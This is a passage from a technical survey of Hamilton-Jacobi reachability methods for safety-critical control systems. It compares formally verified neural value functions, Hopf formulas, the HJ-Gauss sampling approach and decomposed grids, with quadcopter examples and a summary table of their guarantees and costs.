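In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), Yang, Hu and colleagues formally verify that the set the network marks as safe contains no failure states and that the controller keeps the system inside it. Together, these conditions guarantee that the system stays safe indefinitely from every state in the certified set, which a one-second simulation cannot show.

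The proof works because their networks are piecewise linear. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a solver can represent it with a yes-or-no variable and some linear constraints. The solver either proves that no state violates the conditions or returns one that does. Training continues on each counterexample until none remain. Each solver run finds only one, so a faster search first removes as many as it can in batches.

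Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until nothing is left, so Yang and colleagues add a reward for keeping states that can enter the safe set in one step. The solver's running time also typically grows exponentially with the state dimension. Verifying a relatively small network for a four-state system can take more than two hours, so they also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces. They verified value functions for all nine tasks in their benchmark. Earlier researchers had verified related certificates for six-state humanoid and quadrotor models, but training took hours and the certified sets were small.

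The proofs apply to deterministic, discrete-time systems without disturbances. In four dimensions, a fast grid solver is often the easier choice, although it gives no bound on its error.

### Hopf formulas

For some systems it is possible to compute V at a single state without storing it anywhere else. Suppose the Hamiltonian depends only on the slope of V and not on the state, and the failure function l is convex. The Hopf formula then gives the value for the reachable set s seconds ahead:

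V(x, s) = max over q of { q · x − l*(q) + s H(q) }

Here q is a candidate slope, and l*(q) is the largest value of q · y − l(y) over all states y. Each q defines an affine function, q · x − l*(q), that never exceeds l. Its slope is q everywhere, so moving s seconds backward in time adds s H(q). Because the function starts at or below l, the result is a lower bound on V for every q, and the largest of these bounds is V itself.

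For example, suppose a point on a line can move at 1 m/s against an adversarial current of up to 0.5 m/s, and the failure set extends 1 m on either side of zero. Then H(q) = 0.5|q|. For a point at 1.2 m and a horizon of 1 s, q = 1 gives the correct clearance of 0.7 m, while q = −1 gives −1.7 m. An optimiser that settles on the wrong slope can make a safe state look unsafe, but it cannot make an unsafe state look safe.

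The formula needs very little memory, but each state and each horizon requires its own optimisation over as many unknowns as there are state variables. It also covers only a limited class of Hamiltonians, and Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) point out in *HJ-Gauss* that most reachability problems fall outside that class. A change of coordinates brings linear dynamics into the right form. For nonlinear dynamics, an engineer can use a linear model and widen the disturbance bound to cover the difference, which keeps the result conservative. In the near-hover quadcopter, replacing tan θ with θ at tilts of up to 22.5 degrees adds at most 0.21 m/s² to the initial wind bound of 0.3 m/s².

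The formula also gives the reachable set for only one time horizon. Taking the lowest value over many horizons gives the union of the reachable sets, which can miss unsafe states. The formula's convexity requirement also rules out a union of several spheres, and solving for each sphere separately and keeping the smallest value brings back the leaking-corner problem.

Hopf solutions can also serve as training labels. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier method that computed these solutions for a linearised model, but note that its results depend heavily on how good they are for the nonlinear system.

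### Random samples instead of a grid

HJ-Gauss is a sampling method for more general Hamiltonians. It adds a small amount of smoothing δ to the equation, which changes V by at most a constant times √δ. If the Hamiltonian in Molu and colleagues' form of the equation were ½|∇V|², a change of variables would turn the smoothed problem into the equation for the spread of heat, whose solution is an average over random points:

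V(x, s) = −(1/c) · log { average of exp(−c · l(y)) }

with c = 1/δ and each y drawn from a normal distribution around x with variance δs in every dimension. For any other Hamiltonian, the algorithm chooses c so that the quadratic form matches at the current estimate, solves again, and repeats. Storing N samples takes memory proportional to N times the state dimension.

The repetition does not generally converge to the solution of the smoothed equation. Molu and colleagues bound the gap by the size of the terms they discard, and the bound weakens where c changes rapidly from state to state. Less smoothing brings the equation closer to the original, but in the quadratic case it also makes c larger, so a few samples near the failure set dominate the average and the method needs more samples.

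The method's relative error was between 3 and 20 per cent on pursuit games small enough to solve on a grid. For a 45-state game between rockets, the main evidence for the estimate is that it almost stopped changing between repetitions, which does not measure its distance from the true answer. Molu and colleagues also applied the method to 100,000 simulated starlings, but with a separate value function for each flock, so they did not solve a single problem with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

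### Comparison with a decomposed grid

| Guarantee | What it covers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | All but a fraction ε of the certified states | Random starting states; simulations include the worst disturbance | About 76,000 simulations for ε = 0.001, in any dimension |
| Formal verification | Every certified state, for unlimited time | Deterministic discrete-time model | Over two hours for a small four-state network; grows exponentially |
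| Hopf lower bound | One state at one moment | Linear model whose error lies within the disturbance bound | One optimisation per state and horizon |
| Decomposed grid | Every state, under the worst disturbance | Self-contained subsystems and a failure set that splits | Depends on the largest subsystem |

Of the four methods, only the decomposed grid has handled a ten-state quadcopter in wind over an unlimited time horizon. Its remaining weakness is grid error, which the sound bounds on grid cells described earlier don't cover here because they assume no disturbance. Local grid repair can correct a neural value function, but only where the grid fits in memory.

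The decomposed safe set of Herbert and colleagues accounts for wind but requires an empty rectangular room. Jang and Xiao's network handles any arrangement of spherical obstacles but does not model wind and covers only the next second. Adding wind to the network would require training against an adversary, as the gradient-free method does, and running the statistical test on simulations with the worst-case wind, which nobody can compute exactly in ten coupled dimensions.
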